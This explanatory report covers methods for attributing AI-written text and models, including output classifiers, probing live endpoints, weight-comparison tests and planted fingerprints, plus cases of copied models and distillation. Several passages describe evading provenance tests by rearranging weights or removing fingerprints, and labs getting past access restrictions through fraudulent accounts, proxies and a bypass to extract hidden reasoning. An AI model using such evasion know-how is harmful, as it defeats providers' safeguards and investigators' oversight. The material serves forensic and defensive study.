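Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Much of the difference is in word choice. GPT-4o tended to use "certainly" and "such as", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". A classifier still identified the correct model 88.9% of the time after the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words. When they replaced the text with "xxx" and kept only the layout, the accuracy was 73.1%.

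The differences also remained after another model rewrote the answers. Accuracy was 91.4% for paraphrases, 91.8% for Chinese translations and 58.1% for summaries. However, Sun and colleagues trained new classifiers on the rewritten texts. An investigator rarely knows whether or how somebody rewrote a text, so accuracy in a real case would probably be lower.

New model versions are a bigger problem. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Sun's method on texts of 90 to 220 words from five model families. The method identified the right family 99.6% of the time for the versions it had trained on, but only 72% of the time for later versions. Changing the type of text and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) lowered accuracy only to 95%. When all three changed, accuracy fell to 65%.

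Ko and colleagues also built their own method, which adapts a copy of a language model to each family's writing, then checks which copy gives the disputed text the highest probability. It was right 84% of the time on later versions and 74% when everything changed. That is a clear improvement, but the error rate is still high for a test with only five possible answers.

### When the source is not on the list

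In all of these tests, the true source was one of the models the classifier could choose from. If the true source is missing, a classifier that has to choose will attribute the text to the wrong model. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training and then tested the classifier on Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT.

Letting a classifier reject every candidate does not reliably prevent wrong attributions. Ko and colleagues tested this option with GPT, Claude and Gemini as the candidates. Their system rejected about 70% of the texts from two unrelated models, but at most 0.4% of those from seven recent DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax and Kimi models, so an investigator with a text from one of those seven would almost always have got a wrong name.

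In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading AI models who had written each of a set of stories, news articles and opinion pieces, without giving them a list to choose from. The texts were by 34 models from 11 labs. The best detector, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right lab for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of those from the other eight labs. It rarely identified the exact model, and did so for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

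Another detector, Claude Opus 5.5, also identified the developers of two models released after it. Investigators might therefore be able to trace an unreleased model to its developer from its prose, though probably not from a command log like Hugging Face's.

The three strongest detectors misattributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude, perhaps because the models' developers had trained them on Claude's outputs. A verdict of "Claude" therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.1 for Claude over Kimi K3, so it barely helps to tell the two apart. Testing 100 emails instead of one would not help, because the detector would make the same mistake on most of them. The distinction matters to investigators because Anthropic has logs to search, while someone running Kimi K3 on private hardware leaves none.

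The same detectors can sometimes identify a human author, which could help if the operator left a ransom note or other writing. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 55% of about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous peer reviews. But this works mainly for people who have published a lot. Opus 5.5 was given 91 stories by unknown authors and identified none of the writers.

### Short, edited and constrained texts

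*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a model's fingerprint remains as the evidence gets worse. The study used eight models from different families, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Evidence | Right model named |
|---|---|
| Full answer | 81% |
| Full answer, paraphrased | 72% |
| Paraphrased, without its opening and closing words, formatting, capitals or punctuation | 56% |
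| 50 words of that altered text | 22–27% |

The kind of task affected accuracy as much as the editing did. In a test on new prompts, the classifier was right for 95% of arguments and pieces of advice, but only 36% of texts that the model had rewritten from a user's draft. A model's habits show less when someone else has supplied the content. This makes phishing emails harder to attribute, because they often copy the wording of a real bank.

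Code probably has some of the same problem because a program has to work, but the programmer still chooses the names, comments and layout. Tests on essays cannot show how large the errors would be for code, so a lab would need separate tests on programs of the relevant kind.

The lab would also need samples in the right language. A classifier that Modarres and colleagues trained on English answers correctly classified 35% of Persian ones, and one trained on Persian answers correctly classified 20% of English ones.

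Classifiers can also learn to recognise which generator made an image, but they too have trouble with generators they were not trained to identify. According to *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026), most research has dealt with GANs, which are older and generally easier to identify, or has identified only a generator's architecture. An architecture is weak evidence against a company if its competitors use the same one. Some systems can answer "unknown" when an image matches no generator they know. The paper instead adds images of unknown origin to the training data to make its classifier more reliable on unfamiliar generators.

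### Questioning a live system

If investigators can query a running system, they can choose prompts that bring out the differences between models. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) uses eight, including questions about who created the model, requests it should refuse, and prompts that mix languages. A classifier then compares the set of answers with those of known models.

LLMmap identified 42 model versions with 95.3% accuracy, even when the system prompts and settings were new to it. With three questions, its accuracy was about 90%. It did worst on Llama 3 70B, which it confused with another company's retrained version. Accuracy fell to 81% for models left out of training and added to the reference database later. The researchers also built a separate check for whether a model was missing from the database, which was right about 82% of the time.

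Retrained models are even harder to recognise. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to try to identify the parent of each of 22 suspect models, and LLMmap ranked the right parent first for only five. An operator can also interfere with the test. Pasquini and colleagues found that a defence against two kinds of question cut accuracy by more than half, though they recovered most of the lost accuracy by asking different questions.

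In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used LLMmap on 24 endpoints (the addresses to which customers' software sends requests) belonging to three unofficial resellers. Eleven endpoints gave answers that matched a different model from the one on sale. For example, two resellers' "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, a much cheaper open-weight model.

To measure LLMmap's error rates, the researchers set up six endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the advertised models in 3% of tests and missed the substitutes in 5%. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised model would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance is a poor explanation for 11 flags. But Zhang and colleagues are right that a match does not prove which model a reseller is using. LLMmap can only match answers to models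 in its database, and the reseller may be using a similar model that is not in it.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Sometimes investigators already suspect a particular model and want to compare the live system with a known copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical test for this. It sends the same prompts to both endpoints several times and measures how similar the answers are, by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It then calculates a distance:

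D = S(A,A) + S(B,B) − 2 × S(A,B)

S(A,A) is the average similarity between two answers from endpoint A to the same prompt, S(B,B) is the same for endpoint B, and S(A,B) compares an answer from A with one from B. The difference between the endpoints is D = S(A,A) + S(B,B) − 2S(A,B). If answers from the same endpoint agree at 30% of positions and answers from different endpoints agree at 20%, D is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2. D should be close to zero if both endpoints serve the same model in the same way. To find out how large D could get by chance, an investigator can shuffle the answers between the endpoints many times and recalculate D each time.

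With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, a test by Gao and colleagues detected every swap between models from different families and about 75% of swaps between closely related Llama models. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The same model can produce different outputs if the provider has compressed its weights to save money, added a watermark or changed the system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, found that when Model Equality Testing had to tolerate such legitimate changes, it lost all its power to detect an endpoint that answered 10% of 200 requests with a substitute model.

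The company's own test had a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. It detected the 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but never detected it in one setting where the substitute was the previous version of the same model. The test requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can use it only for open-weight models.

Investigators often want to prove that two systems run the same model, but these tests are poorly suited to that. If a test finds no difference, the models may be the same, or the sample may have been too small to reveal one. In the trial on the six known endpoints, Model Equality Testing missed 19% of the substitutions. A finding of no difference is useful evidence of a match only if investigators know how often the test would have detected the other plausible models.

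### Asking the model its name

The simplest test is to ask the system which model it is, but the answer is weak evidence. An operator can put any name in the system prompt. Models also misidentify themselves without being given a false name, often because their training data included another model's answers. Pasquini and colleagues found that OpenChat 3.5 called itself ChatGPT and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4. Only one of the models they tested correctly stated its exact version.

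In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models about their identity indirectly, for example by hiding the question in a story or picture. The share of conversations in which a model directly gave a wrong identity ranged from 0% to 82%. The questions were meant to cause mistakes, so these rates are probably higher than investigators would see with a plain question.

Some models can identify their own family fairly reliably. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic named the right family in 314 trials and gave confused answers in only four. None gave its exact model name. If a reseller's "GPT-5" identifies itself as a different model, investigators have good reason to run a proper test, but the answer alone is not proof.

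### What a match would add to a finding

At present, a match is most useful as a lead. It does not identify the operator, but investigators can use it to decide which provider to approach first. Finding the text in that provider's logs would be much stronger evidence than a match in style. Style can also count against a suspect's explanation, for instance if they claim to have used only Gemini and the texts look nothing like Gemini's.

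Before anyone relies on a match to accuse a company or a government, the lab that ran the test should publish how often its method misses the true source and how often it names the wrong one. It should give separate false positive rates, not just an average accuracy, for close relatives of the suspected model, models that resemble it because of their training, and models that were not on the list of candidates. It should measure these rates on recent versions of the models and on texts of the same length, language and type as those in the case, with similar editing. For a live system, the tests should cover the system prompts and settings that an honest operator might use.

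These tests have to be large. If a method makes no false matches on 1,000 independent texts, its true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 0.3%, which is far too high for searching a large collection of documents. Ideally, someone other than the method's inventors would choose the test texts and keep their sources secret until the lab had given its answers.

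## Comparing weights to show that one model derives from another

Retrained models are hard to recognise from their outputs. Investigators who obtain a model's weights, for example from a seized server or a public download, have much better ways of testing whether it derives from a known model.

### Identical files

The simplest test compares the hashes of two weight files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's content. Identical files have identical hashes, and different files are so unlikely to match by chance that investigators can ignore the possibility. They can therefore recognise an unmodified copy of a public model in minutes, without running it.

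Changing a single weight gives the file a completely different hash. Fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further) usually changes many weights slightly, and so does compressing them to save memory. Comparing hashes therefore can't distinguish a slightly retrained copy from an unrelated model.

### The independence test

A model's weights start as random numbers that training never completely erases, so a retrained copy still resembles its parent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether two models began from separate random numbers.

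The test relies on hidden units, the intermediate values that a model calculates inside each layer. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the model's answers. The random starting weights have no preferred order, and ordinary training treats all units alike, so every order is equally likely. Unit 1 in one model is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 1 in an unrelated model than to resemble its unit 2,000. In a retrained copy, however, unit 1 usually still resembles unit 1 in the parent.

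The basic test has three steps:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of one model many times, and measure the similarity after each shuffle.
3. Count the shuffles that give a similarity at least as high as the original order.

If k of T shuffles do so, the p-value is:

p = (1 + k) / (1 + T)

If none of 99 shuffles reaches the original similarity, p is 0.01. Unrelated models would produce a result this extreme only 1% of the time, whatever data their developers used. A faster version matches each unit with the most similar one in the other model and checks whether the matched units are in the same positions. It can give much smaller p-values because it requires no shuffling.

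Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. The faster version gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. The test detected no relationship between two models that the researchers had trained on the same data, starting from different random numbers.

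In the same study, outputs were a poor guide to ancestry. CodeLlama derives from Llama 2, but its outputs differed more from Llama 2's than the outputs of two unrelated models did.

Someone who wants to hide a copy can rearrange its weights without changing its answers, which defeats the exact test. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that tolerates rearrangement and also works on models of different shapes. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be. Its results for the related pairs were close to zero. It also identified which layers of a larger Llama model Meta had kept to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, so it could help when a developer has reused only part of a model.

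Neither version can show which of two related models derives from the other, or whether both derive from a third. A model trained only on another model's outputs counts as unrelated to it, because their weights started as different random numbers.

### Weight directions and internal representations

Other methods produce a similarity score instead of a p-value. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, treat a model's weights as one long list of numbers, which defines a direction in a space with billions of dimensions. They found that this direction barely changes once the main training has converged, and that forcing it to change damages the model. Rearranging the weights also changes the direction, so HuRef compares three combinations of weights that the known rearrangements don't affect. Zhu and colleagues later found other rearrangements that evade HuRef.

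HuRef's scores can also fall after heavy retraining. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 with several models derived from it. The score was 0.99 for a model given 370 million tokens of further training, 0.50 for one given 13 billion, and 0.23 for Llemma. Yet the independence test easily identified Llemma as a derivative of Llama 2, so a low score can still be strong evidence of derivation if unrelated models score much lower.

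REEF itself compares what happens inside the models when they process the same 200 texts. It records the values in one layer after each text and makes a table for each model of how similar those values are for every pair of texts. It then calculates how closely the two tables agree:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Here Kᵢⱼ is the first model's similarity for texts i and j, and Lᵢⱼ is the second model's, after each table is adjusted so that every row and column averages zero. A score of 1 means the two tables have exactly the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues reported an average score of 0.997 for models derived from Llama 2 and 0.22 for unrelated models.

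*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 14 models from seven families and found a much smaller gap. Related pairs averaged 0.84 and the 84 unrelated pairs averaged 0.72, with overlapping ranges. All the unrelated pairs scored above 0.5, the level below which REEF treats models as unrelated. Part of the problem is the formula, which can give 0.976 for two sets of random numbers. But even after Tang and colleagues corrected it, one Qwen model was slightly more similar to a separately trained Qwen model than to its own fine-tuned version. They suspect that models trained on similar data for similar purposes learn similar representations.

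REEF is still useful for finding leads. In *Beyond QA Matching*, it ranked the right parent first for 15 of the 22 suspect models and in the top three for 21. LLMmap ranked the right parent first for five.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compared several methods on LeaFBench, a standard set of related and unrelated models. At a false positive rate of 1%, REEF recognised 63% of the relationships and HuRef 94%, which gives likelihood ratios of about 63 and 94. Zhang and Goldstein's own method, MDIR, made no errors. It takes the numbers that each model uses to represent tokens, finds the rotation that best aligns the two sets, and calculates the probability that unrelated models would align so well.

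They also replaced the vocabulary of a small Qwen model and trained it further. MDIR found no significant match with the parent after 1.6 billion tokens, but an overwhelming one after 3.3 billion. The match became clearer with training, presumably because the new token representations had to fit the layers inherited from the parent.

### Planted fingerprints

A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give a set reply to a secret question. An investigator can then test a suspect model just by asking the question. Suppose a developer plants ten such replies, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each one. If the replies are independent, the unrelated model has about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving three or more.

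A planted fingerprint is difficult to keep in place. *ImF* (2025) points out that the secret questions and replies often have little to do with each other, so they stand out from the model's normal behaviour. Zhang and colleagues note that others may be able to remove a fingerprint, that planting one can make the model slightly worse, and that it is too late to plant one in a model already in circulation.

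### The order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether one model derives from another that works only by querying the suspect model and needs no planted fingerprint. Language models memorize passages from late in their training slightly better than earlier ones. Developers normally shuffle the training data, so an unrelated model should not show the same pattern. The test checks whether the suspect model gives higher probabilities to the later passages in a sample of the developer's training data.

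The correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the sample has to be large. The probability that chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.01 or more is about 16% with 10,000 passages and roughly 10⁻²³ with a million.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models derived from Pythia and OLMo, two families whose training data is available in the order it was used. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six. The three weakest results for Pythia came from models that had become much worse than their parent at predicting ordinary text. The test also works with little extra effort when a provider returns only text and not probabilities.

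Investigators often have only text from an incident. One version of the test can use text alone, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most incidents leave behind. Another needs only a few hundred tokens, but the developer has to retrain part of its model several times with the data in a different order. Most trials of this second version used very small models, and it could no longer detect the link between models after a modest amount of further training on the suspect model.

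Both versions require the original training order, which developers may refuse to publish for commercial or copyright reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

The test also strongly suggested (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that the developers of a widely used Pythia model had trained it on the version of the dataset with duplicates, although its documentation lists the version without them.

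The tests differ greatly in what investigators need:

| Test | Access to the suspect model | Needed from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The exact file | A copy or its hash |
| Independence test, MDIR | Weights | Weights |
| HuRef | Weights, or a fingerprint that their holder calculates | Weights or a published fingerprint |
| REEF | Values inside the running model | The same values |
| Planted fingerprint | Replies to questions | The secret questions and replies |
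| Training order | Token probabilities or replies | Training passages in order |

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

In May 2024, two Stanford undergraduates and a recent collaborator announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that users soon noticed it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from the Chinese company ModelBest. The models had very similar structure and code, with some variables renamed, and Llama3-V recognised special symbols that ModelBest had newly defined.

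Both models could also read characters on ancient Chinese bamboo slips, and they made the same mistakes. ModelBest's team had spent months scanning and labelling the slips and had not published the data, so the two models could hardly have learned these mistakes from a common public source. Training on MiniCPM's answers could in principle also produce shared mistakes, but a test described in an article on BestHub pointed to the weights themselves. When testers added a little random noise to MiniCPM's weights, the resulting model behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V.

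The two students apologised on June 3 and admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). The authors also withdrew the model.

### Pangu and Qwen

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was harder to resolve. Huawei published the model on June 30, 2025. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports that on July 4 an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper claiming an "extraordinary correlation" between Huawei's model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. According to an Efficient Ops article on the dispute, the average correlation was 0.927. HonestAGI concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning it had built a larger model from Qwen's weights instead of training one from scratch.

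Huawei's laboratory denied this the next day, saying that it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model and that it had developed the model on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It acknowledged using other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That is compatible with the denial, because a developer can reuse code and still train its own weights.

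HonestAGI's method compares models' attention weights, which a model uses to relate each token to earlier ones. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the method measures how widely these weights are spread in each layer, using their standard deviation. This reduces billions of weights to a short series of numbers. Two unrelated models could have a similar series if, for example, the weights generally spread out more in later layers. A correlation of 0.927 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how high the correlation is between unrelated models of similar design.

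Zhang and Goldstein object that methods like this give a similarity score without a p-value, so users must set a threshold using models whose ancestry they already know. They also found that this method recognised 99.2% of the relationships in LeaFBench at a false positive rate of 1%, which makes HonestAGI's claim worth taking seriously. But HonestAGI accused Huawei of enlarging a model in this way, and LeaFBench doesn't include any models like that.

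HonestAGI later deleted its analysis from GitHub, but an archived copy survived, according to The Decoder. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu among "models of unclear origin" in a further comparison and stressed that their method is not meant for direct accusations. Neither the correlation nor the denial settles the dispute. Dated training records from Huawei and several independent tests on the published weights would be useful evidence.

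### Composer and Kimi

In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model it had built on Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5, without mentioning Kimi. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that a developer found an internal identifier referring to Kimi in a response from Cursor's API. The identifier alone was weak evidence, but Cursor then confirmed the connection, and a co-founder acknowledged that the announcement should have mentioned Kimi.

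In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership. Proof that one model derives from another therefore does not establish theft.

According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. That implies the later training used about three times as much compute as the original, probably far more than in the tests on Llemma. A weight test might still have worked, but investigators should be careful about assuming so. Cursor later built Composer 2.5 on the same version of Kimi, so a match with Kimi alone could not show which Composer model someone had copied.

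### False claims of ownership

An accuser can use a real match to support a false claim. Most of these tests do not show which model came first, so a company could copy a rival's model, retrain it and accuse the rival of copying. An accuser could also search for odd questions that both models happen to answer the same way, then present them as a fingerprint it had planted earlier. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that conventional fingerprints are vulnerable to false claims.

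Publishing a hash of the weights when training ends would help with the first problem. The hash keeps the weights secret but lets others verify later that the developer had that exact file on that date. A developer can also publish hashes of its secret questions and replies, or of its training order, so that it can't invent them later to fit the suspect model. But a thief could publish a hash of the weights first, so investigators should also look for records of the training itself.

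Restricting the accuser's choices also helps. *ImF* describes a method called Chain & Hash, in which the owner selects the set replies cryptographically. This makes it harder to pick replies that the accused model already produces. An independent tester should also put the same questions to unrelated models, especially ones trained on similar data. If those models also produce the supposedly secret replies, the claim fails.

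Developers may be reluctant to hand over their weights for such a test. HuRef therefore lets a developer publish a fingerprint with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the fingerprint came from the weights without revealing them. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a more compact fingerprint that could make such proofs easier and serve as a standard public record of a model. But a company that stole the weights could also produce a valid proof, because the proof shows only that the fingerprint was calculated correctly from them.

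### From ancestry to the operator

If the weights match those of a model that its developer never released, investigators can narrow their search to a leak, a theft or someone inside the company. After a failure, they could also test whether the parent model behaves in the same way. If it does, that would suggest that the later model inherited the fault.

Tracing a model to an open-weight ancestor does almost nothing to identify its operator. If investigators seized the server behind an attack and found a retrained copy of Qwen on it, they would learn only that somebody had started from a public model. To find the operator, they would have to establish who rented the server, who paid for it and who logged in.

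## Accusations that one model was trained on another's outputs

A developer can copy much of what a rival's model does without obtaining its weights, by training a new model on the rival model's answers. This is called distillation, and the rival's model is called the teacher and the new model the student. Comparing the two models' weights usually can't reveal that one was trained on the other's answers.

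By the end of September 2026, American companies and government agencies had accused eight Chinese developers of distilling US models without permission. Each accusation combines two claims, that a company collected a model's outputs and that it trained its own model on them. A provider's account records can support the first claim, but they don't show what the company did with the outputs. Evidence of training has to come from the accused company's model or its training records. The accusers have published much more about collection than about training.

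### How distillation works

The developer sends prompts to the teacher, saves the answers, and adjusts the student until it finds those answers more probable. For each answer, training reduces this quantity:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is token number t of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives that token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token adds 2.3 to the total if the student gives it a probability of 10%, but only 0.1 if the probability is 90%.

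Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is common and often legitimate. In January 2025, DeepSeek openly trained several small models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. The disputes are about whether the other model's developer gave permission. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and it says the labs it accuses got access through fraudulent accounts. Many of those labs wanted the reasoning that Claude writes before its answer, because a model trained on the reasoning learns more than one trained on the answer alone.

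One model can also help train another without supplying text to imitate. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme so that the grades could guide the training of DeepSeek's own model. A model trained this way could improve without picking up Claude's wording, in which case a test for that wording would find nothing.

### The first accusations

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, but published no evidence. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested outputs.

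Anthropic gave more detail that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic had high confidence in all three attributions. It cited internet addresses, infrastructure, request metadata (technical details that accompany a request) and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

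The link to individual researchers would be strong evidence, but Anthropic published none of the metadata. The quick move to a new model is weaker evidence, because many ordinary customers also want the latest model.

Anthropic offered less evidence for the second claim. Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the labs' gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely.

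In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation attack yet on its models. Uren (2026) dates the alleged attack from April 22 to June 5, and CyberScoop reports that Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

### Kimi K3 and the timing defence

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused the company of covertly distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who wrote that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

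Anthropic had in fact launched Fable 5 on June 9, so the gap was about five weeks. That is still far too short to train such a model from scratch, but it could be enough to add distilled reasoning, which developers often do near the end of training. Moonshot could also have used answers from older Claude models before Fable 5 launched. Xian's argument therefore limits how much Fable could have contributed to K3, but does not rule out a contribution.

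### Anthropic's September report

In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven labs, again with high confidence.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
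| SenseTime | Not given | Not given; bought transcripts from data vendors |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given; ran a proxy service through a shell company |

The periods differ too much for a simple ranking. For example, DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. Some exchanges also did not supply text for a student model to copy. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software.

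The June and September figures for Alibaba are barely compatible. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June accusation fell within the period covered by the September figure, that figure includes about 122 million more. If those all came after June 5, Alibaba averaged about 2.2 million a day for eight weeks, compared with a peak that Anthropic puts at nearly 3 million. Anthropic may also have found earlier traffic that it had missed in June.

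Several labs used the same proxy networks, so some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who attributed the whole pool to Alibaba would have blamed it for the other labs' requests.

### Customers who thought they were using Kimi

Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot allegedly showed Claude's answers to its customers as Kimi's and saved at least some of them for training. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek picked out customers using outside coding tools and sent selected requests to Claude.

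The requests contained material that a lab would be unlikely to invent. One user, who Anthropic believes is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for help analysing camera footage of one person's movements around Chengdu. Other users exposed working passwords for a Russian government database and internal code from large Chinese companies.

This is good evidence that the requests came from real users, but weaker evidence of who rerouted them. A dishonest reseller could have advertised Kimi and supplied Claude, although it would have needed cheap or stolen access to profit. Customers who bought directly from Moonshot and saved the answers could help settle this, because Anthropic could search its logs for the same text.

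If Anthropic is right, investigators cannot assume that an answer from Moonshot's or DeepSeek's service that summer was written by the company's own model. They might find the request behind a harmful answer in two companies' logs, under the customer's name at Moonshot and under a fraudulent account at Anthropic.

### The US government advisory

On September 8, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

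The agencies listed the American models that each company had supposedly used, and some of the entries can't be right as written. They said DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before at least eight of the 12 existed. Later updates to R1 and V3 might explain some of these entries, but not GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies gave.

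The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so Moonshot would not have needed a fraudulent account to collect its outputs. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's report mainly describes Moonshot using Opus and attributes the only attempts on Fable it mentions to Zhipu. The agencies may have had better information, and mistakes in the list would not prove anyone innocent, but no single entry deserves much weight without the records behind it.

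The agencies' only claim about the Chinese state's role was that the campaigns were "likely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, this does not mean that the government directed them.

### OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot

On September 30, OpenAI accused people working for Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). There were 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when OpenAI stopped the campaign.

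Users averaged only about four prompts each on the two busy days, so few of the accounts would have looked suspicious on their own. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to Moonshot and was unsure whether the rest was related. Johnson found no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution, and OpenAI declined to provide any "for security reasons".

Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of using a similar technique against Claude, which gives OpenAI's claim some support. But Anthropic also accused DeepSeek of the same thing, and in August outside researchers told OpenAI about a similar weakness. The technique alone is therefore weak evidence against Moonshot in particular.

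### Replies and interests

None of the three labs that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations, and none of the six companies in the advisory answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because lawyers often advise it whether or not a client is at fault.

The Chinese government has responded on the companies' behalf. In July, its commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. CTILS's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* reports that, after the advisory, the ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique. The claim that distillation is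 neutral concerns whether it is wrong, not whether Moonshot or Alibaba did it. The same is true of the objection, which Shen reports from several AI experts, that a model's outputs are not copyrighted.

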